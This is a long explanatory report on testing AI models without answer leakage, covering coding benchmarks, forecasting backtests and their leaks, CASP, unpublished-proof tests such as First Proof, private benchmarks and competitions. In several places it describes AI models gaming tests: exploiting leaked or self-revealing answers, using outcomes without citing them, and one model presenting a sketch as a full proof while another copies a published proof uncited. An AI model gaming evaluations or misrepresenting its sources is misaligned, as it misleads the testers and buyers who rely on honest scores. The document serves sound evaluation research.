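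Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) address that gap in *Introducing FrontierCode*. Their company, Cognition, had maintainers write 150 tasks for their own projects. Each maintainer must write a valid solution that differs from the standard one and confirm that it passes, then write a deliberately poor one and confirm that it fails. For complex tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the names and wording in each solution, which would remove the `get_annotation` problem. Knowing the standard solution does less harm here because the maintainer has to look for others, though one person will not think of them all. Cognition reports 81% fewer scoring errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, but it sells a coding agent, and outsiders cannot easily check the figure because the company does not plan to publish the tasks.

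Tests of behaviour also miss some of what maintainers care about. *SWE-Gate* (2026) therefore tests separately whether the code works and whether it meets constraints taken from code reviews. FrontierCode scores both together, and failing any requirement that its author considers essential results in a score of zero.

One FrontierCode task shows how hard it can be to tell a real standard from an incidental detail. The task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same, but the solution fails because the maintainer requires the whole message to go through the function. The maintainer has good reason to require this, since a later change to the function would otherwise split the message in two. In an ordinary review,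 the maintainer could explain that and the contributor could change a few lines, but a model gets no such comment during the test.

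## Forecasting past events and forecasting real ones

Forecasting allows the cleanest comparison between finished and unfinished work, because a tester can ask the same kind of question before or after its answer exists. For example, "How many vehicles will Tesla deliver this quarter?" can be asked about the current quarter or any past one, with the same instructions and scoring rule. The actual outcome is the reference answer, so nobody has to judge whether an unusual answer is as good as the published one, as they would when testing a model on contracts or bug fixes.

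In a backtest, a model answers questions about a past quarter and can be scored at once. A live forecasting tournament is a prospective test with questions about the current quarter, so the model can't be scored until the outcomes are known. If the two sets of questions are equally hard, a model that does better in the backtest has used information that a real forecaster would not have had.

### The Brier score

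Most of these tests use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. For example, a model might give an 80% chance that Tesla will deliver more cars than last year and a 30% chance that OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by March. If the first event happens and the second doesn't, the model scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, an average of 0.065. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 1.

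A forecaster's average score depends heavily on the questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test in which half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses at the coin tosses averages 0.125. Another who has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses averages about 0.10, which looks better because lower scores are better. Averages from a backtest and a live test are therefore comparable only if the questions have a similar mix of difficulty.

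### Questions that give away their own answers

Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which a backtest can leak answers, including through the choice of questions. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 could use this question because her death had settled it. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a "yes" could not have been confirmed by 2025, and the question would have been left out of the test. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can therefore work out that the answer is "no" without searching the web or remembering her death.

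The same reasoning can point to "yes". One dataset contained only questions that had been settled by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which only a war could have settled so early. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset had been settled before their deadlines. In another dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew when they had been settled. If a model would otherwise score 0.20 on those questions, answering them all perfectly would improve its average score by 0.02. Paleka and colleagues show that models could take this shortcut, but not that they do. Testers can remove it by using only questions whose answers would be known by the date of the test, whatever the outcome.

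Some researchers instead generate questions from old news reports, which adds a form of hindsight. One such question was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. By the researchers' own subjective estimate, over 90% of its dataset has this fault, and even weak classifiers answered the dataset's yes-or-no questions with more than 80% accuracy. News also omits quiet outcomes. A company that closes early in the year gets little coverage afterwards, so a question about its third-quarter revenue, which would be zero, is unlikely to appear.

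### Search engines with date limits

Forecasting systems usually search the news before they answer. In a backtest, the tester tells the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January but highlighted the October prize.

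El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often this happens. They took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched for pages from before each question opened. A language model then graded about 100 pages per question.

| At least one page per question contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
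| Major information from after the date limit | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

The model's grades matched human ones on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

The leaks occurred in several ways. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with unchanged text and a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal outcomes. For example, if a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war, it reveals that there was none by 2024.

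To measure how much leaks matter, El Lahib and colleagues had the open model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 events from 2025. It scored 0.242 when it saw only clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 when it saw only pages with major leaks (lower is better). These questions were chosen because a search had turned up the answer. If 41% of questions improved this much and the rest did not improve, the average score would improve by about 0.055. The experiment did not test a mix of leaky pages and many clean ones, which is what a real system would see. Backtests on recent events leak less because page owners have had less time to make changes. Of the pages that Google returned for questions from 2021, 46% contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

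Even if a search returned only old pages, it would rank them using information from today. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020, a prominent result explained the Electoral College, which had little to do with that date until the riot at the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently displayed the city's Institute of Virology. The pages may be genuine, but a model can infer from their ranking what will turn out to be important.

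El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching frozen copies of the web, saved before the outcome. One existing system does this but lets a live Google search rank the saved pages, so the ranking problem remains. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) instead places a language model between the agent and the web to block pages that are too new or reveal the answer. Such filters are hard to check. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) audited 2,272 search results from its own system, but the auditor was another language model, which had to distinguish reports that an event had happened from mentions that it was scheduled. Paleka and colleagues point out that when a filter removes an updated page, it also removes what the page said before the update. That earlier text may have pointed to the wrong outcome, so the model does not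 see evidence that could have misled a forecaster at the time.

### Knowledge cutoffs and borrowed forecasts

Testing a model on events from after its knowledge cutoff works only if the stated cutoff is right. Developers publish this date to tell users when answers may be out of date, and it may not cover later training on users' feedback. A version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly stated that Presidents Biden and Xi had met on 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a November meeting. A product's hidden instructions can also give the model later information. Those for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months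 after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

Another weakness of comparing models with people is that a model can copy human forecasts. On the prediction site Manifold, people began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that finds the market's probability and repeats it will match the crowd without forecasting anything. Paleka and colleagues propose giving the model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it.

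### Estimating how much a backtest is inflated

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that comparing a model's scores on events from before and after its cutoff fails as a check for memorised outcomes. They tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of their questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale, because they knew more about the background to events close to their cutoff. This advantage, which Zhang and Stadie call recency, is legitimate, but the check can't distinguish it from leakage.

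Their method uses the following quantities:

- *T* is the model's knowledge cutoff.
- *G* is the date on which a question resolved minus *T*. If *G* is negative, the model may have read the outcome.
- *P* is the model's forecast and *Y* the outcome, so the Brier score is (*P* − *Y*)².
- *X* measures a question's difficulty without using the model, for example through the crowd's forecast at the time.
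- *m* is the model's average Brier score for a given *X* and *G*.
- *m*₀ is the average it would have had from legitimate information alone.

The inflation, *B*, is the average of *m*₀ − *m* over the questions with negative *G*. Since lower Brier scores are better, the correction adds it back:

adjusted score = measured score + *B*

For events after the cutoff, *m*₀ equals *m*, because a model cannot have memorised what had not happened. For earlier events, nobody can observe *m*₀. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, the data are consistent with any value of *B* from 0 to 1 − *m*. If a model scores 0.15 on old questions, its inflation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85, and more questions would not narrow the range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff therefore do not prove that a backtest is uncontaminated.

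The tester needs outside information, which can come from the known cutoff date. A regression discontinuity assumes that legitimate knowledge fades gradually with time, whereas memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. A sudden worsening of the score at that date then measures leakage, but only for events just before it. Extending the estimate to older events requires assumptions about how *m*₀ behaves for those events.

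A second model that could not have seen any of the outcomes can serve as a reference for the whole period, in a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose the model under test scores 0.12 on events before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, where lower is better, while the reference model scores 0.19 and 0.22 on the same questions. The reference model's score worsens by 0.03 because of recency and difficulty. The tested model's score worsens by 0.08, so its earlier score is inflated by 0.05 and its adjusted score is 0.17. The two models need not be equally good, but their legitimate performance must change by the same amount between the periods. A weak reference model breaks this assumption because it gains little from recent background knowledge, which makes the inflation look too large.

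Zhang and Stadie also model where leakage has the most effect. They assume that a leaked memory pulls the forecast some fraction *w* of the way from the honest forecast to the true outcome. If the honest Brier score on a question is *b*₀, leakage lowers it by *b*₀*w*(2 − *w*). For example, if the model would honestly have given a 40% chance to an event that happened, *b*₀ is 0.36. A memory that pulls the forecast halfway, to 70%, cuts the score to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement a complete memory would give. Leakage improves scores most on questions whose outcome was surprising and widely reported, and hardly at all where the honest forecast was already good.

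### Tests of the method

Zhang and Stadie checked the estimates against a known case by deliberately leaking outcomes to a model. They gave two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, extra training on 95 million tokens of text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. Only one copy's documents stated the outcomes, so both copies learned the same background but only that copy could memorise the answers.

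The copy that had seen the outcomes gained nothing on questions without a planted document. It gained about 0.01 with one document per question, about 0.04 with sixteen and 0.063 with sixty-four. With sixty-four, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth, consistent with the prediction that leakage matters most where forecasts made without it are poor. However, the formula overestimated the inflation on the hardest fifth.

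The discontinuity method detected the planted leak at the right date but overstated its size, showing a jump of 0.052 when the true average inflation was 0.024. The clean copy also had a small jump, of 0.012. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the leaky copy leaned towards "no" everywhere and did worse on later questions. The leaky copy's jump included this drop in performance, so it cannot be used directly as *B* in the adjusted score.

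The next test applied the method to commercial models, using questions from ForecastBench, a live tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs compared with two other companies' models. Comparison with a matched reference model found no significant inflation in any of five models, including several that had failed the simple before-and-after check.

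One comparison did find a leak. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 made before the outcomes were known. Compared with these, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124), but only 60 questions fell before that date. The earlier comparison with other companies' models had put GPT-5.5's jump at 0.034, which was not significant, so even if the leak is real, its size remains uncertain. The method also found jumps of about 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on dated programming problems, exactly at their cutoffs, where earlier research had documented contamination.

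The negative results rule out only large effects, because the tests could not reliably detect inflation below about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model and design. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on ForecastBench in October 2025, while superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts, scored 0.081, a gap of 0.02. A backtest could pass all of Zhang and Stadie's checks and still contain enough leakage to reverse that comparison.

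### Making a model ignore what it knows

Testers would not need a correction if they could stop the model from using later knowledge. The simplest way to try is to give it an instruction such as "use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023". In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this instruction to nine models on 477 questions, some resolved before all the models' cutoffs and some after. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two groups of questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions and 33% for politics questions.

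The remaining 52% is not all memory, since recency and difficulty can also separate the two groups. But Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither could have seen. DeepSeek may have gained partly from background news of late 2024, but the instruction was supposed to exclude that too.

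Models trained to reason at length followed the instruction less well by this measure, although their written reasoning looked cleaner, with 98.8% of it containing no reference to later events. An outcome can influence the probability a model gives even when its written reasoning doesn't mention that outcome.

That finding limits a more elaborate method from *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026). The method splits a model's written reasoning into single claims and finds the earliest date each could have been public. It then reruns the forecast with different subsets of the claims to measure how much each one moves the probability, and calculates the share of their total influence that comes from information later than the forecast date. On 1,942 old questions, this share was 1.0–5.2% for three models given only an instruction about the date, and 4.7–13.1% when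 they could use date-limited search. On 827 questions from after all the models' training cutoffs, where memory could not help, search alone produced a share of 17–19%.

Zhang and colleagues also built a version that deletes the late claims, searches again and forecasts from the approved claims only. This cut the share on old questions to between 0.8% and 1.8%, and accuracy hardly fell. The method is good at catching leaks from search because they appear in the text, but it is weaker against memory because the model that turns the approved claims into a probability still retains the outcomes from training. The small loss of accuracy could mean that the leaks had contributed little or that remembered outcomes replaced them without appearing in the text.

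*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains the model itself to avoid facts from after the date limit. The model earns a reward for accurate forecasts only once none of its sampled answers cites such a fact. Training reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% on stock rankings, athletes' salaries and court cases, and improved performance by 6–13% on some tasks. Zhang and Stadie attribute the improvement to better use of evidence from before the limit. But the reward depends on the sources a model cites, so it could also teach the model to use an outcome without citing it.

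A model trained only on text from before a certain date can't remember later events, if the text is dated correctly. Developers have built such models, but a tester needs a separate one for every forecast date. A good score for one of them also doesn't show how well a customer's chosen commercial model can forecast, because that model was trained on later text.

### Results from live tournaments

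In live tournaments, AI systems have recently matched the best human forecasters. In Metaculus's FutureEval series, developers enter bots that search for news and use one or more language models to estimate probabilities. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and the bots cannot see their forecasts. Metaculus compares the professionals' combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of the ten best bots. It chooses those bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't affect the selection.

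Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means equal performance:

| Season | Bot team's score | Significant win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | No |
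| May–August 2026 | −0.3 | No |

A gap of 20 points in spring 2025 had thus almost disappeared a year later. Both teams answer the same questions, so easier questions alone cannot explain the change. In the latest season, the professionals led by 0.26 points, far less than chance variation between questions (*p* = 0.935), but this does not establish that the teams are equally good. For the previous season, Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have been ahead by a few points.

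Individual professionals remain stronger than individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near tie applies only to the best bots.

ForecastBench results are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the gap had probably closed. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price before they answer. *The copier line*, a critique of these scores, calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Parity on these questions may therefore show only that models and superforecasters both stay close to the market price.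 Metaculus, by contrast, at least hides the professionals' forecasts.

### What live tournaments cost

The spring 2026 season opened on 7 January, and some of its questions resolved only in May. Wilson published the results of the summer season in December, seven months after it began. Developers can release several models in that time. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the main tournament offers $50,000 in prizes every four months, and a smaller one offers $1,000 every two weeks. Professional forecasters are the scarcer resource, and in the spring they answered 99 of the 297 questions.

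A season of 99 questions is too short to reliably detect a small gap in scores. The spring confidence interval implies that scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the true gap were 1.25 points, a tournament would need roughly 1,650 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At three seasons a year, collecting that many would take more than five years, and the bots would have changed long before then.

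Questions from one season also depend on the same large events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasts made in September 2024 about American politics in 2025, nearly all of which depended on the presidential election. A bot that assumed one winner would have done either very well or very badly, so among many bots, the top-ranked one is likely to have made such a bet and won. Testing over several separate periods exposes these bets but takes longer.

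The questions are narrow as well. Their outcomes must be verifiable within months, and their topics depend on the sources that supply them. In the ForecastBench set that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few fixed templates. Just over half of the 914 questions from the betting site Polymarket were about sport. A four-month season cannot include a question about whether a merger will pay off within five years. Researchers can pose that question as of 2018 in a backtest, but the training data of today's models probably includes the outcome.

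## Tests set before the answer is public

Organizers of a forecasting tournament can't score the forecasts until the outcomes are known. Testers can get results within days if the answer already exists but only a few people know it, for example when a laboratory has measured a protein or a mathematician has a proof but has not yet published it. A model then can't remember the answer or look it up, as long as those people have told nobody and nothing close to the answer is already in print, but either condition can fail.

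### Proteins that laboratories have solved but not released

Biologists have run tests of this kind since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding the order of the amino acids is fairly easy, but measuring the shape takes a lot of laboratory work. In the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years, research groups try to predict the shape from the order.

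*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes CASP's procedure. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures that have not yet appeared in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive. The organisers publish the amino-acid sequences, groups send in predictions, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures without knowing which group made each one. To avoid delay, a laboratory can deposit its structure in the archive, which notifies the organisers and withholds the structure, currently for eight weeks. If CASP chooses the protein, it asks the laboratory to block public access to any information about the structure.

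*Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14* attributes the credibility of the results to this timing, since every prediction is made before the structure is public. It also helps that the reference answer is a physical measurement, so a prediction cannot lose marks for differing from it in style, as a contract or a bug fix might. According to CASP, many predictions in the 2020 round, when DeepMind's AlphaFold2 made its breakthrough, were about as accurate as experiments. The models could not have achieved this by memorising the structures.

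The proteins are not a random sample, though. For the 2024 round, 56 research groups offered 103 structures, according to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*, and they could offer only proteins whose shape they had measured or expected to measure soon. *Protein target highlights in CASP15* reports that 5 of the 98 targets released in 2022 had no structure ready in time, so the organisers cancelled them. The mix also changes between rounds. After progress levelled off in some areas in 2024, CASP focused its 2026 round on problems that deep learning has not yet solved, so a lower average score in 2026 would not mean that the methods had got worse.

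### Benchmarks that keep adding new tasks

Most professions have no archive that holds finished work back for eight weeks, but testers can use a rolling benchmark, which draws on tasks that have only just become public. LiveCodeBench adds programming contest problems with their release dates, so testers can limit scoring to problems released after a model's knowledge cutoff. SWE-bench-Live does the same with GitHub issues. LiveBench draws on recent news and research papers and keeps its newest questions private, as Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*.

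Models often score lower on newer tasks, but the drop is hard to interpret. SWE-bench-Live reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the same software around it, solved 43% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19% of SWE-bench-Live's newer issues. The newer issues came from 93 projects instead of 12, and people had not screened them for unclear descriptions, so part of the gap reflects difficulty. A drop exactly at a model's training cutoff is better evidence that it remembers the answers. Zhang and Stadie found such drops for two older models on programming problems, but mostly not for newer models on forecasting questions.

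*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured how well 80 models predicted 7,000 recently published texts, including news stories, fiction, papers and code files. New text can still repeat old text. The test needs no questions or reference answers. If a model gives the next token a probability of *q*, that token adds −log₂ *q* bits to the total, so a token with a probability of one half adds one bit and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds ten. The score is the total as a percentage of the text's original size, and lower is better.

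Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 9.2% on English fiction and 3.2% on C++ code. Programming languages are more regular than fiction, which explains some of the difference. But programmers also copy code, so a file from July may contain much older passages that the model was trained on, and the scores can't show how much of the difference comes from each cause. Tan and colleagues remove near-duplicates from the collection, but this does not remove passages copied from older sources. They accept that recent publication alone does not make a test set free of contamination.

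### Ten unpublished proofs

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians began a series of tests called First Proof by posting ten questions from their own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). They had proved each answer in about five pages but had not put the proofs online or presented them in talks. They uploaded encrypted copies of the proofs and unlocked them about a week later.

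Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the team tested the best public models on the questions and got correct answers only to the ninth and tenth. Both questions were closely related to published work. The ninth extended a theorem that the question's author had published in 2024. The model's answer to the tenth was better than the human one, but its main idea was already in an older paper. Martin Hairer, who wrote the first question, had once posted a short sketch of the proof on a personal website. One model found the sketch and cited it as if it were a detailed proof.

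Anyone could try the questions during that week. OpenAI ran an unreleased model and at first thought that six of its ten answers were probably correct. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it withdrew one of the six. It also said that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked promising, asked the model to expand some proofs after experts commented, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems. Howlett notes that the rules barred mathematical help from people, and *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls OpenAI's input a clear breach. OpenAI described the supervision as limited but conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like". The organisers did not enforce rules or grade the answers, so they could not determine how much credit the model deserved.

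For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the tests themselves, on GPT-5.5 Pro alone and on three university-built systems that call commercial models many times. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts refereed the answers, which were labelled with code names such as Ocelot and Badger. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, the best system, passed on six, and server errors stopped it from answering another.

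A pass meant that the mathematics was sound or easy to repair. The organisers told referees not to grade a correct and comprehensible answer below "minor revisions", however poor its writing or citations. Three systems passed on a problem by the geometer Richard Schwartz, all by adapting a proof he had already published for a similar question. ProofCouncil followed parts of Schwartz's paper line by line, including its labels, and never cited it. The organisers note that a journal would probably have rejected such a submission immediately. But on another problem, ProofCouncil found a new approach that impressed the referees.

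The choice of problems affects the score too. Contributors first tried the candidate problems on several models with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any of the final ten. The organisers dropped two candidates because the answer followed quickly from existing papers. This check removed some contamination but also favoured problems that were hard for AI, so ProofCouncil's 60% is not the share of all unpublished lemmas that it could prove. (A lemma is a minor result on the way to a larger one.)

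The third batch, in October 2026, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages instead of 8. Wrong answers could now score below zero, to encourage systems to decline problems they could not solve. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results, and First Proof (2026) gives some of the costs in its press release:

| System | Main model | Correct answers out of 10 | Cost |
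|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | not stated |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (declined five) | not stated |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open model | 0 | about $2,000 |

OpenAI's model alone had passed on five problems in June, so its score rose by two. The model was newer, but the problems and the scoring rule had also changed. With ten problems in each batch, a difference of two is about one standard error, so luck could explain it. Running the June model on the October problems would have shown whether those problems were easier. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, none of them a rerun of an older one, although the June run had cost only $117.

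The batch stopped being a blind test on 14 October, when the organisers published the answers. Later that month, *Continual Graph Memory* used the same ten problems to test another system, with a language model comparing its results with the published answers. That system worked offline, but the test was still a post-hoc benchmark because the answers were already public.

Testers who choose problems that nobody has solved have no answers to keep secret. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof, so the test needs no reference answer or referees. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two and that four other models solved none. A test this hard separates models poorly, because a model that could solve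 3% of problems like these would still have a one-in-eight chance of solving none of the 68. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that contamination remains possible, because parts of a solution may already be in the literature even if nobody has noticed.

### Private tasks

An encrypted answer protects a test only until the answer is released. To reuse a test, its owner also has to keep the tasks private. Scale AI published 731 tasks from its SWE-Bench Pro test but withheld 858 others drawn from public projects and 276 drawn from start-ups' private code. In the first results, from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each solved about 23% of the public tasks. On the tasks from start-ups' code, GPT-5 solved about 15% and Claude Opus 4.1 about 18%.

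Contamination of the public tasks could explain the drop, since the start-ups' code was not on the public web, but it could equally be that the start-ups' code was harder to work on. The change in ranking is also weak evidence, because a 3-point gap on 276 tasks could easily be luck.

Outsiders cannot investigate further because they cannot read the private tasks. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in its audit only because they were public, and the private ones may have the same faults. A developer may also have access to a private test. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, an earlier test of several hundred unpublished problems, and has access to some of the problems and solutions. That does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but competitors and buyers have to take its word.

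A commercial model runs on its developer's servers, so even a tester who shows a test to nobody else must send the tasks there. Sculley and colleagues therefore propose treating a test as leaked as soon as somebody posts it online or sends it to a model. Many companies offer settings that prevent them from storing a user's text, but the tester has to trust the company to honour those settings and every colleague to switch them on.

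The rule is strict, since a company that receives a task does not necessarily train on it. Some test owners check for training by publishing half of a test and comparing a model's scores on the two halves. A higher score on the public half suggests that the model has seen it. Equal scores are weaker evidence that it has not, because a company that kept the private half from an earlier run could have trained on both.

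### Competitions

If a test can be used only once, testers can give it to every model at the same time. This is Sculley and colleagues' main argument for competitions, in which many teams attempt a new task before a deadline. The tasks are equally new to all teams, and the organisers can collect the correct answers after the models are final. In CAFA 5, a 2023 competition, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against functions that laboratories had discovered in the meantime. The Konwinski Prize froze each coding model for three months and then tested it on GitHub issues that had appeared since.

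Competitions can still leak information about their tests. In a contest to detect alien radio signals, the organisers processed the files in order of their correct labels, so competitors could read the answers from the timestamps. In an earthquake prediction contest, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data. Sculley and colleagues argue that thousands of competitors find such faults quickly, and that organisers who are used to deliberate cheating are well prepared for accidental leaks.

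They also answer the objection that a deadline may shut out good late entries. They say that combining the submissions to a competition hardly ever improves on the best one, so latecomers have little left to add. They also argue that if companies simply tested models on their own work instead, the field would lose shared knowledge of why models succeed or fail.

A harder problem is that the safest competitions run every entry on the organisers' computers with no network connection. A company that keeps its model secret will not hand over a copy, so this design excludes most of the models that buyers want to compare. Letting those models answer over the internet would break the authors' own rule about leaks. The results also date quickly, because a model released a month later cannot enter on equal terms. Sculley and colleagues accept this loss of repeatability as the price of a clean test.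 (All of them work or have worked for Kaggle, a competition platform owned by Google.)

Their paper also contains evidence that reusing an old test sometimes does little harm. When researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that thousands of papers had used, the ranking of the models hardly changed. But those models had learned from a fixed set of training images, whereas a language model's training data may include the test.

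### Unpublished work that somebody has seen

Two disputes in the autumn of 2026 show how unpublished work can reach an AI company, although they concern discoveries rather than benchmarks. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) cover the dispute.

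The same month, Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

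These accounts do not establish that either model learned from the unpublished work, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data or the logs. Similar results do not prove copying, since two groups working on the same problem may reach the same answer independently. But a company can use unpublished work without training on it, for example if an employee hears that a certain method works and points the model towards it. Statements about training data and access to conversations do not rule out such a hint.

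A test based on secret answers has to prevent leaks through both the models used to try out the questions and the people who know the answers. When First Proof's organisers tried out their first questions in early 2026, they turned off data sharing, but Google still kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. For the second batch, contributors could show their problems to a model only through a service that retained nothing. They also agreed not to work for or advise AI companies between March and September, which makes a hint less likely to reach a developer's staff. An outside expert still had to check each proof before the test, so its secrecy also depended on that expert.

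## Testing a model inside live work: designs and evidence from medicine

When a model is tested inside live work, the answers can't leak because nobody knows the outcomes yet. Hospitals are a good place to study such tests because they record outcomes and have long experience with trials. However, evaluations of language models in health care are still typically retrospective, according to *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026).

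Four designs come progressively closer to live work:

| Design | What the tester compares | What stays unknown | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of logged cases | A new model's response with the old model's, or with later behaviour in real use | The new model doesn't see how the session continued | The user cannot react, and the model may have trained on the log |
| Silent run | The model's output with the staff's decision and the later outcome | Staff don't see the output, and nobody knows the outcome | Nobody acts on the output |
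| Staged or alternating introduction | Teams or weeks with the tool and without it | Nobody knows the outcome | Other changes at the same time, and habits that staff pick up from the tool |
| Randomised trial | Randomly chosen people or cases with the tool and without it | Nobody knows the outcome, and graders may not know who had the tool | Chance, and a poor measure of success |

Every design except the replay uses open cases, which rules out training contamination and run-time leakage. These designs can also take cases as they arrive, which stops testers from choosing or wording them with the result in mind. Hindsight can still affect the scoring if the graders know how a case ended.

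### Replaying real conversations

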